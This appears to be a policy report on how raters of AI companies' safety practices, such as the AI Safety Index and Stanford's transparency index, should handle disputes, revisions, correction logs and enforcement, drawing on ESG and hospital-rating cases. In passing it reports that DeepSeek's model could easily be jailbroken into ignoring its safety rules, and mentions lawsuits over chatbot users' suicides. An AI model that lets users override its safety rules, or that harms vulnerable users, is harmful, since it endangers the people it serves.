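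EleutherAI then had to correct its own post. An early version did not acknowledge that the index gave a point for making a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) fully available. The post now admits the error and expresses regret. The Stanford team had pointed out that developers who release their weights can earn points on six indicators. EleutherAI replied that OpenAI's GPT-4 had earned five of those six points without releasing its weights. The two sides could therefore agree on the fact and still disagree about whether the index valued openness enough.

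### Which complaints were about facts?

A firm's complaint is about a fact if a document could settle it. If both sides accept the document but disagree about whether it satisfies the indicator, the complaint is about how to apply the method. If they agree that the model fails the indicator but one side considers the indicator unfair, the complaint is about the method itself.

| EleutherAI's complaint | Stanford's rule or reasoning | Kind of complaint |
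|---|---|---|
| The paper names the owner of the computers | Documentation must state the information or explicitly point to it | Mostly fact |
| The documentation links to details of the data | Documents about BLOOM, the model BLOOM-Z was built from, may not cover BLOOM-Z | Fact, if the documents cover both models |
| The license already sets out the usage rules | Developers must explicitly state who may use the model and how | Application of the method |
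| Questions about users don't fit a free model | A developer can earn the point by stating that it doesn't monitor use | Method |
| Stanford should have rated BLOOM instead | The team chose each company's most prominent or capable model, using its own judgement | Method |

Even the first complaint is hard to settle. Stanford's rule seems to allow linked documents, so the team should probably have given BLOOM-Z the point if the paper contained the answer. But a link to a long paper may not count as explicitly pointing to one sentence inside it. Such ambiguity is common. In 2023, two researchers separately scored every company using the same definitions, and they initially disagreed on 148 of the 1,000 scores.

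EleutherAI's counts suggest that much of the 32-point gap between the two scores came from disagreements about the method or its application, so its 85% is not a good estimate of what BLOOM-Z would have scored if Stanford had found every document. EleutherAI's authors were also rating a model that they or their colleagues had helped to build. Neither problem excuses any factual errors in Stanford's 53%.

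The Stanford team had a reasonable answer to the complaint about unsuitable questions, because one sentence saying "we do not monitor downloads" would have earned a point. EleutherAI also reasonably objected that it was unfair to penalize researchers for failing to deny things nobody suspected them of doing. No correction process can settle this disagreement. Stanford could change its indicators for the next edition or publish the objection, but it would have been wrong to raise only BLOOM-Z's score and keep the same rule for everyone else.

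### How Stanford changed the process

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the second edition of the index, asked companies to report on all 100 indicators themselves. The researchers stopped searching the web for evidence partly because they might have missed something, which was one of EleutherAI's main complaints.

The companies submitted their reports in February 2024, and the team scored them in March. In April the companies contested scores by email and in video meetings, and the results came out in May. The published reports show where a company disclosed something useful but the team considered it too little for a point. Readers can therefore see some of the disagreements, whereas the team previously kept the whole exchange private.

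This process probably reduced factual errors, but it also let developers avoid being scored. The team asked 19 developers for reports and scored only the 14 that agreed. Cohere and Inflection, which had both scored below average in 2023, declined. xAI was also asked and got no score.

The third edition closed this loophole. Wan and colleagues again asked for reports, but they gathered the evidence themselves for six companies, including xAI, which tied for last place. As before, companies could then discuss and clarify their scores with the team.

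Bommasani and colleagues also let companies disclose new information while contesting their scores, and these disclosures raised the average score by 14.2 points. This makes sense for a transparency index, because the public learns something each time a company earns a point this way. It would be risky in a safety rating, because a company that saw a bad draft could quickly write a policy and claim credit for it. The 2023 rule works better for safety ratings because it let companies cite only information that was already public on 15 September, when the team stopped collecting evidence.

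The companies also approved the release of their 2024 reports. That is reasonable for a document that mostly contains a company's own statements, but no company should be able to veto publication of its safety grade.

### What the Summer 2026 Index offers

The Future of Life Institute's survey lets companies add facts that the institute's staff couldn't find elsewhere, and the institute publishes the answers. But the survey doesn't show companies what the staff did find, so a company could answer all 35 questions and still not know that the institute's evidence sheet on it misquoted a safety report.

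It is unclear whether the institute shows companies their evidence sheets or grades before release. If it does, it should say so beside the results, because readers would have more reason to trust the evidence. Otherwise, companies can't spot mistakes until the results are published. They can still email the institute a correction, but the first news stories may already have repeated the error.

Showing companies the results could also catch clerical mistakes. OpenAI would probably have noticed quickly that the Summer 2026 edition gave it two different grades.

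The clearest public reply was Mistral's objection, reported by Axios, to how the Index treats open-source developers. It resembles EleutherAI's complaint about questions that suit companies selling a service better than groups releasing a model. Mistral's objection is also about the method, so the company could accept every fact in its evidence sheet and still object to its F.

Mistral argues that customers can add their own safety controls, but the institute might answer that customers can also remove them. Readers would learn more from seeing both arguments next to the grade than from finding one in a news story. The results table could link to companies' replies.

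In the institute's announcement of the December 2025 edition, Cumming quotes three professors who criticize the industry but does not quote any rated company. That is normal for a press release, and large AI companies have no trouble getting attention. A published reply is useful mainly because it lets readers who see only the scorecard find out what the company disputes.

### A workable timetable

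The timetable below is for a rater that, like the Future of Life Institute, has a small staff and an outside panel. Days are calendar days.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The rater sends each company its evidence sheet, the indicators, the cut-off date for evidence and the name of a contact |
| 14 | Deadline for corrections, each with a supporting document |
| 21 | Staff have answered every request and send the corrected sheets to the reviewers |
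| 49 | Reviewers submit their final grades |
| 50 | Each company sees its own grade and the main reasons, in confidence |
| 57 | Deadline for pointing out clerical errors and for sending a reply of up to 300 words |
| 60 | The rater publishes the grades, evidence, accepted corrections and replies |
| 90 | Deadline for complaints about this edition |
| 132 | Someone who did not work on the grade has decided every complaint |

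The two weeks for corrections match what Stanford allowed in 2023. The EU's two working days would be too short, because the facts in a safety rating may come from a company's security, legal and research teams. The four weeks for grading are about what the Future of Life Institute had between sending out its evidence sheets and publishing the results in early July. The 30 working days for the last step match the EU's target for answering stakeholders.

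Companies should correct the evidence before reviewers see it. Reviewers who have already given a D may be reluctant to change it and might read a late correction as an excuse. Correcting the evidence early also lets staff handle all contact with companies, so no company needs to lobby a reviewer or know who graded what.

It is less clear whether companies should see their grades before publication. They could leak the grades, prepare a publicity campaign or threaten to sue. But a company can't write a useful reply to a grade it hasn't seen, and ten days gives it fairly little time to cause trouble. A rater that has had problems with leaks could show companies only the reasons for their grades before publication and add their replies a week after.

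This process would add about a month to an edition, though some of that time could overlap with the survey, especially if the institute followed IOSCO's suggestion and sent companies a partly completed form. The extra work looks manageable. The Index has 333 combinations of company and indicator. If all nine companies contested entries as often as the eight companies did with Stanford in 2023, the staff would get about 29 requests. They might get more, since many of the Index's indicators are broader than Stanford's yes-or-no questions.

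A one-person project could do much less and still be fair. It could email each company a link to a draft, wait two weeks, fix any errors and publish the replies it receives. It would have nobody independent to decide complaints, but it could ask another rater to review serious ones.

### How the process can go wrong

Companies can use review before publication to delay a bad grade. A legal department might ask for another week, then for a meeting the week after. The rater should announce the publication date at the start and keep to it. If a company sends a correction late, the rater can deal with it after publication and record any change in a public correction log. But if the rater already knows that an error is serious enough to make a grade wrong, it should withhold that grade until it has checked.

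Some companies will lobby for a better grade while claiming to correct facts. The rater's staff should accept corrections only in writing, ask for a supporting document that existed on the cut-off date, and publish a short description of every change they make. Stanford's promise of privacy in 2023 may have encouraged companies to speak freely, but it also meant outsiders couldn't check why scores changed. If a company has good reasons to keep a security document confidential, the rater can say that it saw the document without publishing it.

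If a company persuades the staff to read an indicator more generously, the staff should apply the new reading to every company. For example, if Meta shows that a policy covering its contractors should count as a whistleblower policy, the staff would need to check whether any of the other eight companies has a similar policy. Bommasani and colleagues tried to apply the same standard to all developers when they scored the reports, and raters need to do so again after companies contest their scores.

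Legal threats are harder to deal with, particularly for a small nonprofit facing a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A rater is in a stronger position if it has kept its sources, corrected errors promptly and clearly separated facts from opinions. EU law requires ESG raters to state that their ratings are their own opinion, and AI raters could easily do the same. They could also announce in advance that they will disclose any legal demand to change a grade, which might deter companies from sending weak ones. A rater that receives a credible claim still needs a lawyer, and several small raters could share the cost of one.

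Many companies won't respond, just as four of the nine didn't answer the institute's survey. The rater should publish on time, say that the company did not reply, and avoid treating silence as agreement. It should not deduct more points for silence at this stage, because declining to proofread someone else's work is little evidence about a company's safety. A second staff member could check the evidence sheets of companies that don't respond, since nobody else will have looked for mistakes in them.

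Companies with more staff are likely to get more corrections. Companies that engaged more with the Stanford team in 2025 scored higher, but that doesn't prove engagement helped, because companies that like to be open may also be more willing to talk to researchers. The pattern also doesn't always hold. OpenAI prepared a report that year and Anthropic submitted none, yet Anthropic disclosed enough to earn nearly every point OpenAI earned, plus some it didn't. Still, EleutherAI worried that the index would become "pay-to-win", with large companies hiring people to write whatever documents earned points.

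The rater would help smaller companies by offering a simple correction form and by checking each successful correction against the other companies' evidence. It could also publish how many corrections each company requested and how many were made. If one company received twelve and the others none, readers could ask whether the staff had checked every company's evidence equally carefully.

If only companies submit corrections, grades will also tend to drift upward, even when companies have equal resources, because a company has an incentive to report a safety test the rater missed but not to report that it received credit for a test it never ran. The rater can reduce this bias by checking a random sample of favorable entries and by accepting corrections from anyone who can document them, including employees, academics and competitors.

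## Revising a rating without hiding the change

OpenAI got a C+ in the December 2025 AI Safety Index and, according to the results table, a C in July 2026. Its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. Between the two editions, the Future of Life Institute added two indicators, changed part of its panel, rewrote some survey questions and gave reviewers new background on American state laws. Any of these changes, or something OpenAI did, could have moved the score by 0.03. Readers who see only the letter grades will probably conclude that OpenAI became less careful.

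### Four kinds of revision

Raters revise their work for different reasons, and readers need different information each time.

| Revision | What changes | Example | What the rater should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| New edition | The evidence, and the grades based on it | The Summer 2026 Index follows the Winter 2025 one | Cut-off date, companies, reviewers and method used |
| Method change | How evidence turns into grades | The institute adds an indicator on military use | Old rule, new rule, reason, and effect on each grade |
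| Correction | A mistake in something already published | The staff misquoted a company's safety report | Date, old and new wording, and whether a grade changed |
| Restatement | A grade already published | The rater recalculates last year's grades with this year's indicators | Old and new grades side by side, with the reason |

If the misquotation had lowered a company's grade from D+ to D, fixing it would be both a correction and a restatement. Restatements need the most care because other people have already used the old grade. If a rater replaces a D with a D+ without noting the change, a journalist who accurately quoted the D will look careless.

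### Why a grade can move when the company hasn't

The Index has changed in every edition, although its grading scale has stayed the same.

| | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Reviewers kept from the previous edition | – | 5 | 6 | 6 |

A comparison of the indicator lists in the two 2025 editions shows that the Future of Life Institute added four, dropped two and moved one. The total rose by only two, which understates the change. The two dropped indicators tested how well models resist attacks. In the summer, the institute had urged DeepSeek to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability", meaning that users could easily get its model to ignore its safety rules. In the winter, DeepSeek's grade for Current Harms rose from a D- to a D+. The grade may have risen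 because the model became safer, or because the institute dropped tests on which the model had presumably done badly.

The lobbying indicator moved from Governance and Accountability, where it was one of five indicators, to Information Sharing, where it is one of ten. If reviewers weight indicators equally within a domain, its share of the overall grade fell from 3.3% to 1.7%. A company that lobbies hard against safety laws would gain from the move without changing its behavior.

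New reviewers can also change grades. The Future of Life Institute described its 2026 panel as "largely unchanged", but two of the eight members had left and one had joined. Six of the eight companies graded in both editions got a lower grade for Risk Assessment in 2026, although the domain's six indicators were the same. Most of the industry may have gotten worse at testing, the panel may have been stricter, or the material it received may have made it stricter. The survey now asked about the independence of outside testers, and the grading sheets listed relevant provisions of laws in California, New York and Illinois. The institute said this list was not a rubric, but reviewers who had just read what the law requires may well have expected more.

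Sometimes the evidence points to a real change. In Summer 2025, the institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants on biological risks. A year later, it reported that no company had run such trials on the flagship models it assessed. This might partly explain Anthropic's fall from a B to a C+ in Risk Assessment. A lot can also depend on which model the staff choose and when they stop collecting evidence.

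Ranks are even less reliable than grades as a sign of change, because they also depend on other companies' scores. Alibaba Cloud rose from eighth place to sixth in 2026 while its score fell from 0.98 to 0.87. The institute highlighted Meta's rise from sixth to fourth. Meta's score improved, but the scores of xAI and Z.ai fell so far that Meta would have come fourth even with its old score.

### What the trend arrows show

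The 2026 results table includes a row of Winter 2025 grades, with an arrow beside each one that has since changed. The Future of Life Institute kept these grades as published in December and did not revise them to include the two new indicators.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Arrow in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | None |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | Down |
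| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | None |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | Up |
| Z.ai | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | Down |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | None |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | Down |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | Down |

The institute says that keeping its indicators "largely stable" lets it track how companies' practices evolve. Since 35 of the 37 indicators carried over, that claim is reasonable for a large change such as xAI's. But the arrows show changes in letter grade, so they depend on where the grade boundaries lie. OpenAI got a downward arrow after its score fell by 0.03, while Google DeepMind fell by 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud by 0.11 without getting one. In a domain with four reviewers, one reviewer grading a company a full letter lower could lower its overall score by 0.04, more than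 OpenAI lost.

The institute could print the change in score instead of an arrow, and say which changes are too small to mean much. It could also explain in a sentence why each domain grade moved. Axios reported that the panel accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening their promises to pause development. Yet Anthropic's and Meta's grades for Safety Frameworks rose, OpenAI's stayed the same and only Google DeepMind's fell. There may be good reasons for this. Reviewers credited Anthropic with a commitment to outside audits, for example, and Meta with strong threat modeling, but readers have to infer for themselves why the grades moved as they did.

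### How two new indicators could cost a company its grade

Both indicators added in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, went into Current Harms. The Index sets no fixed weights, so the following example assumes, for illustration, that reviewers weight every indicator equally.

If a company averages 2.4 on the seven old indicators and scores 1.0 on each of the two new ones, its domain score becomes (7 × 2.4 + 2 × 1.0) / 9, or 2.09, a fall of 0.31. Current Harms is one of six equally weighted domains, so the overall score falls by 0.05. OpenAI had 2.31 in December and needed 2.3 to keep its C+. A change like this would have lowered its score to 2.26 and its grade to a C, even if its behavior had stayed the same.

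This probably doesn't fully explain OpenAI's lower grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave OpenAI a C- for Current Harms in December, and this rose to a C in July. Its grades fell in Risk Assessment, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. Since the institute apparently rounds down, the fall from a B to a C+ in Risk Assessment must have lowered OpenAI's overall score by more than 0.05, which is more than the score's entire net drop.

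But the new indicators could still have decided the letter. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, equivalent to 0.12 in a single domain. If all nine Current Harms indicators had equal weight, scoring about half a letter grade lower on the two new ones than on the other seven would have reduced OpenAI's domain score by that much. This is plausible because reviewers noted both OpenAI's strong benchmark results and the lawsuits over users' suicides. But reviewers may already have counted these harms in December, when the institute advised OpenAI to do more to prevent "AI psychosis and suicide", and nobody outside the institute can tell whether they did.

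### Grading one edition with both methods

The institute could find out by asking reviewers to grade the new evidence twice, first with only the old indicators and then with all of them. The numbers below are again imaginary, except for the first and last overall scores, which match OpenAI's.

| Evidence and method | Current Harms | Overall score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| December evidence, old indicators | 2.28 | 2.31 | C+ |
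| July evidence, old indicators | 2.40 | 2.33 | C+ |
| July evidence, all indicators | 2.09 | 2.28 | C |

The difference between the first two rows is the effect of the new evidence, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the new method. Here the new evidence raised the company's score by 0.02 and the new method lowered it by 0.05, so the company would get a downward arrow even though it did slightly better over the period.

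This would take little extra work. Only one domain gained indicators, so each reviewer of that domain would give eight more marks, one for each company that also had a grade in December. The staff should withhold the evidence on the new indicators until reviewers have submitted their first marks, because it is hard to ignore a reported school bombing after reading about it.

Restating the December grades would be harder and probably less accurate. The staff would have to collect evidence about incidents and military contracts as it stood on 8 November 2025, and reviewers would have to disregard what they have learned since. A rater with fixed weights and good records can recalculate old scores much more easily, but it should still show the original ones.

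Changes to the panel need a separate check. Six reviewers served on both of the last two panels, so the institute could compare the averages of those six alone to see whether any letter grade would be different. It should publish only the letters, to keep the newcomer's marks confidential. This comparison wouldn't catch reviewers who have become stricter over time. To test for this, the institute could give reviewers one evidence sheet from an old edition, with the company's name removed, and compare their marks with the originals. This would be a rough test, because some reviewers would recognize the company anyway.

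A rater that lacks the resources for any of this can at least say exactly what it changed. Wan and colleagues divide the work on the Stanford transparency index into five steps and state that the 2025 edition changed three of them: designing indicators, selecting companies and gathering information. Stanford CRFM also says that the indicators changed for the first time in 2025, and its reasons include covering new topics and paying more attention to how companies operate.

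### What EU law requires

The European Union regulation on ESG ratings lets raters change their methods but makes it hard to do so quietly. They must review their methods at least once a year (Article 15(8)), and they may change a rating only by following their published method (Article 15(14)). A rater that wants to lower companies' ratings for a new reason should therefore publish the reason first.

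AI raters should announce new indicators in advance, ideally before they collect any evidence. The institute added its indicator on military use while the subject was in the news, and reviewers said they had weighed it only for Anthropic. Announcing it months earlier would have made it easier to show that the institute didn't have a particular company in mind.

Under Annex III, the public gets an overview of changes to the method and learns how often the rater updates its data. Customers and rated companies also get the date of the last revision and the rater's policies on revising its methods and historical data. If a material change in method or data sources has raised or lowered a rating, the rater must tell them why and explain how the change affected that rating. The EU doesn't require raters to give this explanation to the public, but AI raters should publish it, because anyone trying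 to interpret OpenAI's C would want it.

Raters' five-year records under Article 18 must also show any changes to the method. If a panel has no fixed weights, its records would have to include every reviewer's marks and written reasons for a grade to be replicable, because a reviewer might weigh the same evidence differently a year later. The marks can stay confidential, but if the institute deleted them, it couldn't recalculate an average after finding a mistake.

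The temporary regime exempts small raters from the yearly review, the limit on changing ratings, and the record-keeping rules. Once they move to the full regulation, they can ask ESMA to waive the yearly review, but not the record-keeping rules. A small AI rater should keep records from the start, since this mostly means not deleting files.

### How Refinitiv rewrote its old scores

Refinitiv, a financial data company, sells ESG scores that more than 1,500 academic articles have used or mentioned. In *Is History Repeating Itself?*, Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) compared two copies of its database, downloaded in September 2018 and September 2020, using scores for the same companies from 2011 to 2017. The copies didn't match because Refinitiv had changed old scores.

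In the newer copy, the median overall score was 18% lower and the median environmental score was 44% lower. About 59% of the observations (each one company in one year) also moved to a different tenth of the ranking, and only 70% of those in the top tenth were there in both copies.

The main cause was a new method that Refinitiv introduced in April 2020 and applied to past years. The new method gave topics different weights in different industries. It also changed the score for an unanswered yes-or-no question from 0.5 to 0, so companies lost points for questions they had left blank years earlier. Refinitiv announced the change, but anyone who downloaded the data later saw only the new scores.

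The rewriting changed the result of a research test. Berg and colleagues tested whether companies with high environmental and social scores went on to have higher stock returns. They found no relationship in the original data (coefficient 0.001, t-statistic 0.06) but a significant one in the rewritten data (0.031, t-statistic 2.43). In the rewritten data, companies whose scores were one standard deviation higher had returns about 0.94 percentage points higher per year. No investor could have profited from this relationship, because the scores that produced it did not exist yet.

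Refinitiv also kept changing old scores without announcing it. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86% of the historical scores changed, although only 6% of companies had any change in the underlying data. Most of these changes were tiny, and some may have been innocent, because the scores are percentile ranks and correcting one company's data can slightly shift its competitors' scores. But Refinitiv had assured users a year earlier that it didn't change data more than three years old.

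Berg and colleagues suspect a commercial motive. ESG raters compete on how well their scores predict returns, and in the rewritten data, companies whose stock had done well in a given year tended to get better environmental and social scores for that year. This pattern is suspicious but doesn't prove intent, because the penalty for blank answers could have produced it by accident if companies that disclose more also tended to have higher returns.

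AI safety raters could also benefit from changing old grades. After a disaster, a rater might look better if its records showed that it had given the company an F. A rater that wants to show that its grades are improving the industry would benefit from lowering past grades. There is no evidence that any AI rater has done this, and the Future of Life Institute keeps its earlier editions online. But the economists could detect Refinitiv's changes only because they had saved old copies. In January 2021 Refinitiv began to sell access to earlier versions of its data. An AI rater could offer this for free by keeping every version on its website.

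### Ratings that nobody updates

An old grade can also mislead people if the rater leaves it untouched. Zach Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025, so by December 2026 its scores were almost 15 months old. Google DeepMind and Meta have both published new safety frameworks since then. A visitor who arrives from a search engine could easily mistake Meta's 5% for a current score.

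Stein-Perlman has no duty to keep working on the site for free, and deleting it would destroy a useful record. A date beside every score and a notice that the project is inactive would be enough. Under the EU regulation, ESMA must suspend or withdraw an ESG rater's authorization if the rater has issued no ratings for 12 months. An AI rater could reasonably use the same time limit for labeling its grades "archived".

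Even an active rating goes out of date between editions. The Winter 2025 Index dealt with this well by warning that its evidence stopped on 8 November and didn't cover newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 2026 edition is less clear. Its introduction discusses Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June and the government order that suspended it, but the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the release. Readers might assume Anthropic's C+ takes these events into account.

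When major new information about a company could affect its rating, an ESG rater must tell customers and the company how it took the information into account and whether the rating changed. An AI rater could keep a dated list of later events beside the grades and say that reviewers will consider them in the next edition, rather than reconvene its panel after every scandal.

### Version numbers, an archive and a correction log

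A correction log is a dated public list of errors found after publication and the changes made in response. The Index could use one, since even careful reports contain errors. The Summer 2026 edition says it covers "eight companies" but lists nine. For Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary gives the number of indicators as 34, while the web page gives 33. The list has 33, and the survey had 34 questions, which may explain the mix-up. Neither error affects a grade, but someone comparing editions has to count the indicators to find out which number is right.

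A numbering system would show how serious each change is. An edition starts as version 1.0. A correction that changes no grades makes it 1.1, and one that changes any grade makes it 2.0. The method has its own number, which goes up whenever the rater changes the indicators, the scale, the aggregation rule or the instructions to reviewers. A citation might read "Summer 2026, version 1.1, method 4".

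The first three entries below concern real inconsistencies in the Summer 2026 edition, and the last is imaginary.

| New version | Problem | Correction | Effect on grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | The summary says "eight companies" | Change to nine | None |
| 1.1 | OpenAI has a C in the results table and a C+ in the text | Confirm the grade and use it in both places | None, if the table is right |
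| 1.1 | The web page gives values only for whole letters | Add the plus and minus grades | None |
| 2.0 | The staff missed a test that a company published before the cut-off | Add the test and ask reviewers to grade the domain again | D becomes D+, with the D still visible |

Each entry should also record the date and whether staff, the company or someone else found the problem. The Future of Life Institute could link to the log from the scorecard, where people who saw the original grade are most likely to notice it. If a grade changes, the rater should email the company and any journalists it originally sent the results to.

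The archive should contain every version of the report, each at a permanent address, along with the evidence sheets and a spreadsheet of the scores. The Winter 2025 summary and the Summer 2026 report both give the same web address for the full report, and it now leads to the 2026 edition, so someone who follows the link in the older summary will find different grades. The institute took more care with one of its sources, by linking to an archived copy of the leaderboard it used to select companies.

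A rater should also deposit copies of its records with a library or an independent web archive, in case the rater closes or someone questions whether it has altered them. This is especially useful for a one-person project, whose website may disappear when its owner stops paying for it. Such a project could keep its scores in version-control software, which programmers use to record every change to a file. The software would produce most of the log automatically, and the owner would only need to add the reason for each change.

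## Who should enforce the duties

If the Future of Life Institute promised to keep a correction log and then quietly deleted an entry, nobody would have clear authority to make it restore the entry. Careful raters would probably keep such a promise anyway, so enforcement matters more for careless raters, and for careful ones when keeping a promise would embarrass them.

The table lists five ways to enforce the four duties, from lightest to heaviest. The costs are rough guesses for a nonprofit with a few employees.

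| Route | Who acts on a breach | Cost to a small nonprofit | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater's own pledge | Readers, journalists and rated firms, by complaining | A few days to write, then staff time | The rater drops a promise that becomes inconvenient |
| Shared code | The code's host, by publishing the breach or removing the rater | About a week a year | Members go easy on each other, or the worst raters never join |
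| Outside review | The reviewer, by publishing what it found | One to three weeks of an expert's time per edition | The rater picks a friendly reviewer |
| Conditions set by users | Journalists, buyers, insurers or governments, by ignoring the grades | Little, if the conditions match the code | Users don't check |
| Statute | A regulator or court, through orders and fines | A lawyer, formal records and possibly fees | The rater stops publishing, or officials go after raters they dislike |

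### Promises and shared codes

A pledge is easy to make, and in the United States it can have more legal force than it seems to, because a rater that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may be deceiving the public. The Federal Trade Commission has limited power over charities, but state attorneys general can often sue them under consumer protection laws. Unfortunately, the risk of being sued gives raters a reason to promise as little as possible.

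A shared "comply or explain" code makes it harder for raters to stay silent about duties they don't follow, because each rater states publicly whether it follows each duty and gives a reason if it doesn't. A one-person project might write, "I work alone, so I can't offer an independent appeal, but I give companies 14 days to correct the facts." A university center that doesn't rate AI companies could host these statements and check once a year that they are true.

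Credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, had a code like this before the 2008 financial crisis. IOSCO published it in December 2004 and asked agencies to protect the quality of their ratings, manage conflicts of interest and explain any departures from the code. The largest agencies published their own versions but still gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed. Banks that sold these securities chose and paid the agencies, so an agency that refused a high rating could lose the work to a competitor. IOSCO tightened the code in 2008. The EU passed a law in 2009 that required agencies to register, and the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010.

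The failure of that code is strong evidence against letting raters collect fees from the companies they rate, but weaker evidence against voluntary codes in general. AI raters don't charge companies for grades, so a voluntary code for them wouldn't have to overcome the same incentive.

Voluntary codes for ESG raters have a shorter record. Japan's financial regulator published one in December 2022, and an industry group convened by Britain's regulator published another a year later. Britain is now replacing voluntary rules with binding ones, but this doesn't show that its code failed, because the Treasury had begun consulting on legislation before the code came out. Both codes had the backing of a financial regulator, so raters knew that ignoring them might lead to stricter rules. A code for AI raters would lack that threat, at least at first.

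### Outside review

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviews rankings such as the Global Innovation Index, which compares countries. Its statisticians recalculate the ranking many times with different weights and assumptions and report how far each country moves, but they don't tell the publisher what to measure.

A similar review would suit the AI Safety Index because the institute keeps its reviewers' marks confidential. A statistician who signed a confidentiality agreement could recompute all 54 domain scores, check the rounding, and compare reviewers' declarations of interest with public records. Raters could also review each other for free, but SaferAI shouldn't review the Index while SaferAI supplies some of its evidence.

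The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking shows why someone should check a rater's files as well as its published method. In 2021, outside lawyers concluded that staff had changed China's data under pressure from senior officials, which raised the country from 85th to 78th in the 2018 edition. Readers would have gotten a wrong rank even if the published method was sound. The Bank ended the series that year, but the lawyers' findings came almost four years after the edition appeared, and the Bank itself had to commission the investigation. An AI rater should agree to a review before each edition instead of waiting for a scandal.

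### Conditions set by people who use the grades

Before reporting a grade, journalists could ask how the rater reached it, who has a stake in it, and whether the company disputes it. This takes a few minutes, but a striking grade makes a good story even if the answers are poor. Krishan, for example, contrasted Anthropic's first place in the Index with reports linking its technology to a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. The contrast depends on the rank, and a reporter has little incentive to weaken it by explaining how the Index combines its scores.

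Buyers and insurers have more money at stake, but they don't always check either. The federal court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) heard trial evidence about the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that gives US hospitals safety grades from A to F. In 2022 several groups paid between $7,500 and $252,607 for its data. Humana Military, which manages health coverage for military families, wrote to several hospitals urging them to do better on safety measures. Skipping Leapfrog's survey had lowered these hospitals' grades, but nothing in the letters suggested that Humana Military knew they had skipped it.

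An insurer might be more careful if it had to pay for an AI company's mistakes. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would put AI companies' own money at risk, enforce safety standards and organize peer review of incidents. Such an insurer could refuse to use grades from a rater that hides its conflicts of interest. But it would probably see companies' internal records, so it would have little need for outside grades. Commercial insurers may not take on the job. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes them as pulling back from AI.

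### What happens when a company sues

Defamation law gives companies little help against a grade. ARG/US, a research company, rated the safety of charter airlines, and the carrier Aviation Charter sued over a poor rating. In 2005 the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit rejected the defamation claim because the rating was a subjective conclusion drawn from several kinds of data. The same reasoning would probably protect a D grade for Safety Frameworks. It would give less protection to a false statement that a company had run no tests for biological risks. Even then, a well-known company would usually also have to prove that the rater knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

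The Leapfrog lawsuit succeeded by using consumer protection law instead. Five Florida hospitals owned by Tenet Healthcare had stopped answering Leapfrog's voluntary survey during the pandemic. Until 2024, if Leapfrog had no recent score for a hospital that skipped the survey, it filled in the average for similar hospitals on three measures, including hand hygiene. This was a real problem because it let those hospitals benefit from the good scores of hospitals that answered. Leapfrog solved it by giving hospitals that skipped the survey very low scores instead.

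Hospitals without recent scores now got 60 of 400 points on four measures. The average participating hospital got 362 in spring 2025, and the five plaintiffs had scored 370 when they last answered the survey, in 2021. The four measures also made up 31% of a non-participant's grade but only 24% of a participant's.

Judge Donald Middlebrooks of the Southern District of Florida ruled in March 2026 that Leapfrog's way of grading five hospitals was both unfair and deceptive. Leapfrog said on its website that the grades reflected safety and not whether a hospital completed the survey. It also called the method peer-reviewed, but the judge found that it wasn't. He ordered Leapfrog to stop grading the five hospitals this way, withdraw three rounds of their grades and notify everyone who had paid to license the grades.

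Leapfrog had published its method, but the explanation of the low scores was on page 16 of a document that only about 3% of visitors to the hospitals' pages opened. So a rater can't rely on a methodology document to correct a false impression that its scorecard gives. If missing evidence lowers a grade, the rater should say so next to the grade.

It is less clear that the grades themselves were wrong. The two sides' experts disagreed about whether the four low scores made a meaningful difference. The judge thought they probably did, but he also thought that misleading the public would break the law even if the hospitals were poor performers. In *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder*, Binder (2026) called the decision a threat to patient safety and said the trial focused on one nuance of the method. Stet News' *Tenet’s 5-star court victory belies 1-star federal ratings* (2026)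 pointed out that the winning hospitals also did badly in the government's ratings.

The lawsuit also led Leapfrog to change how it grades hospital safety, according to WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (2026). In November, Florida's attorney general sued Leapfrog, and Binder personally, according to LaPointe's *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over 'bogus' hospital grades* (2026).

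The law could still change because Leapfrog has appealed. The schedule in the Eleventh Circuit's *Good Samaritan Medical Center, Inc., et al v. Leapfrog Group* (2026) allows briefs until 18 December. Binder told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that raters in other fields also worry about judges examining any aspect of their methods.

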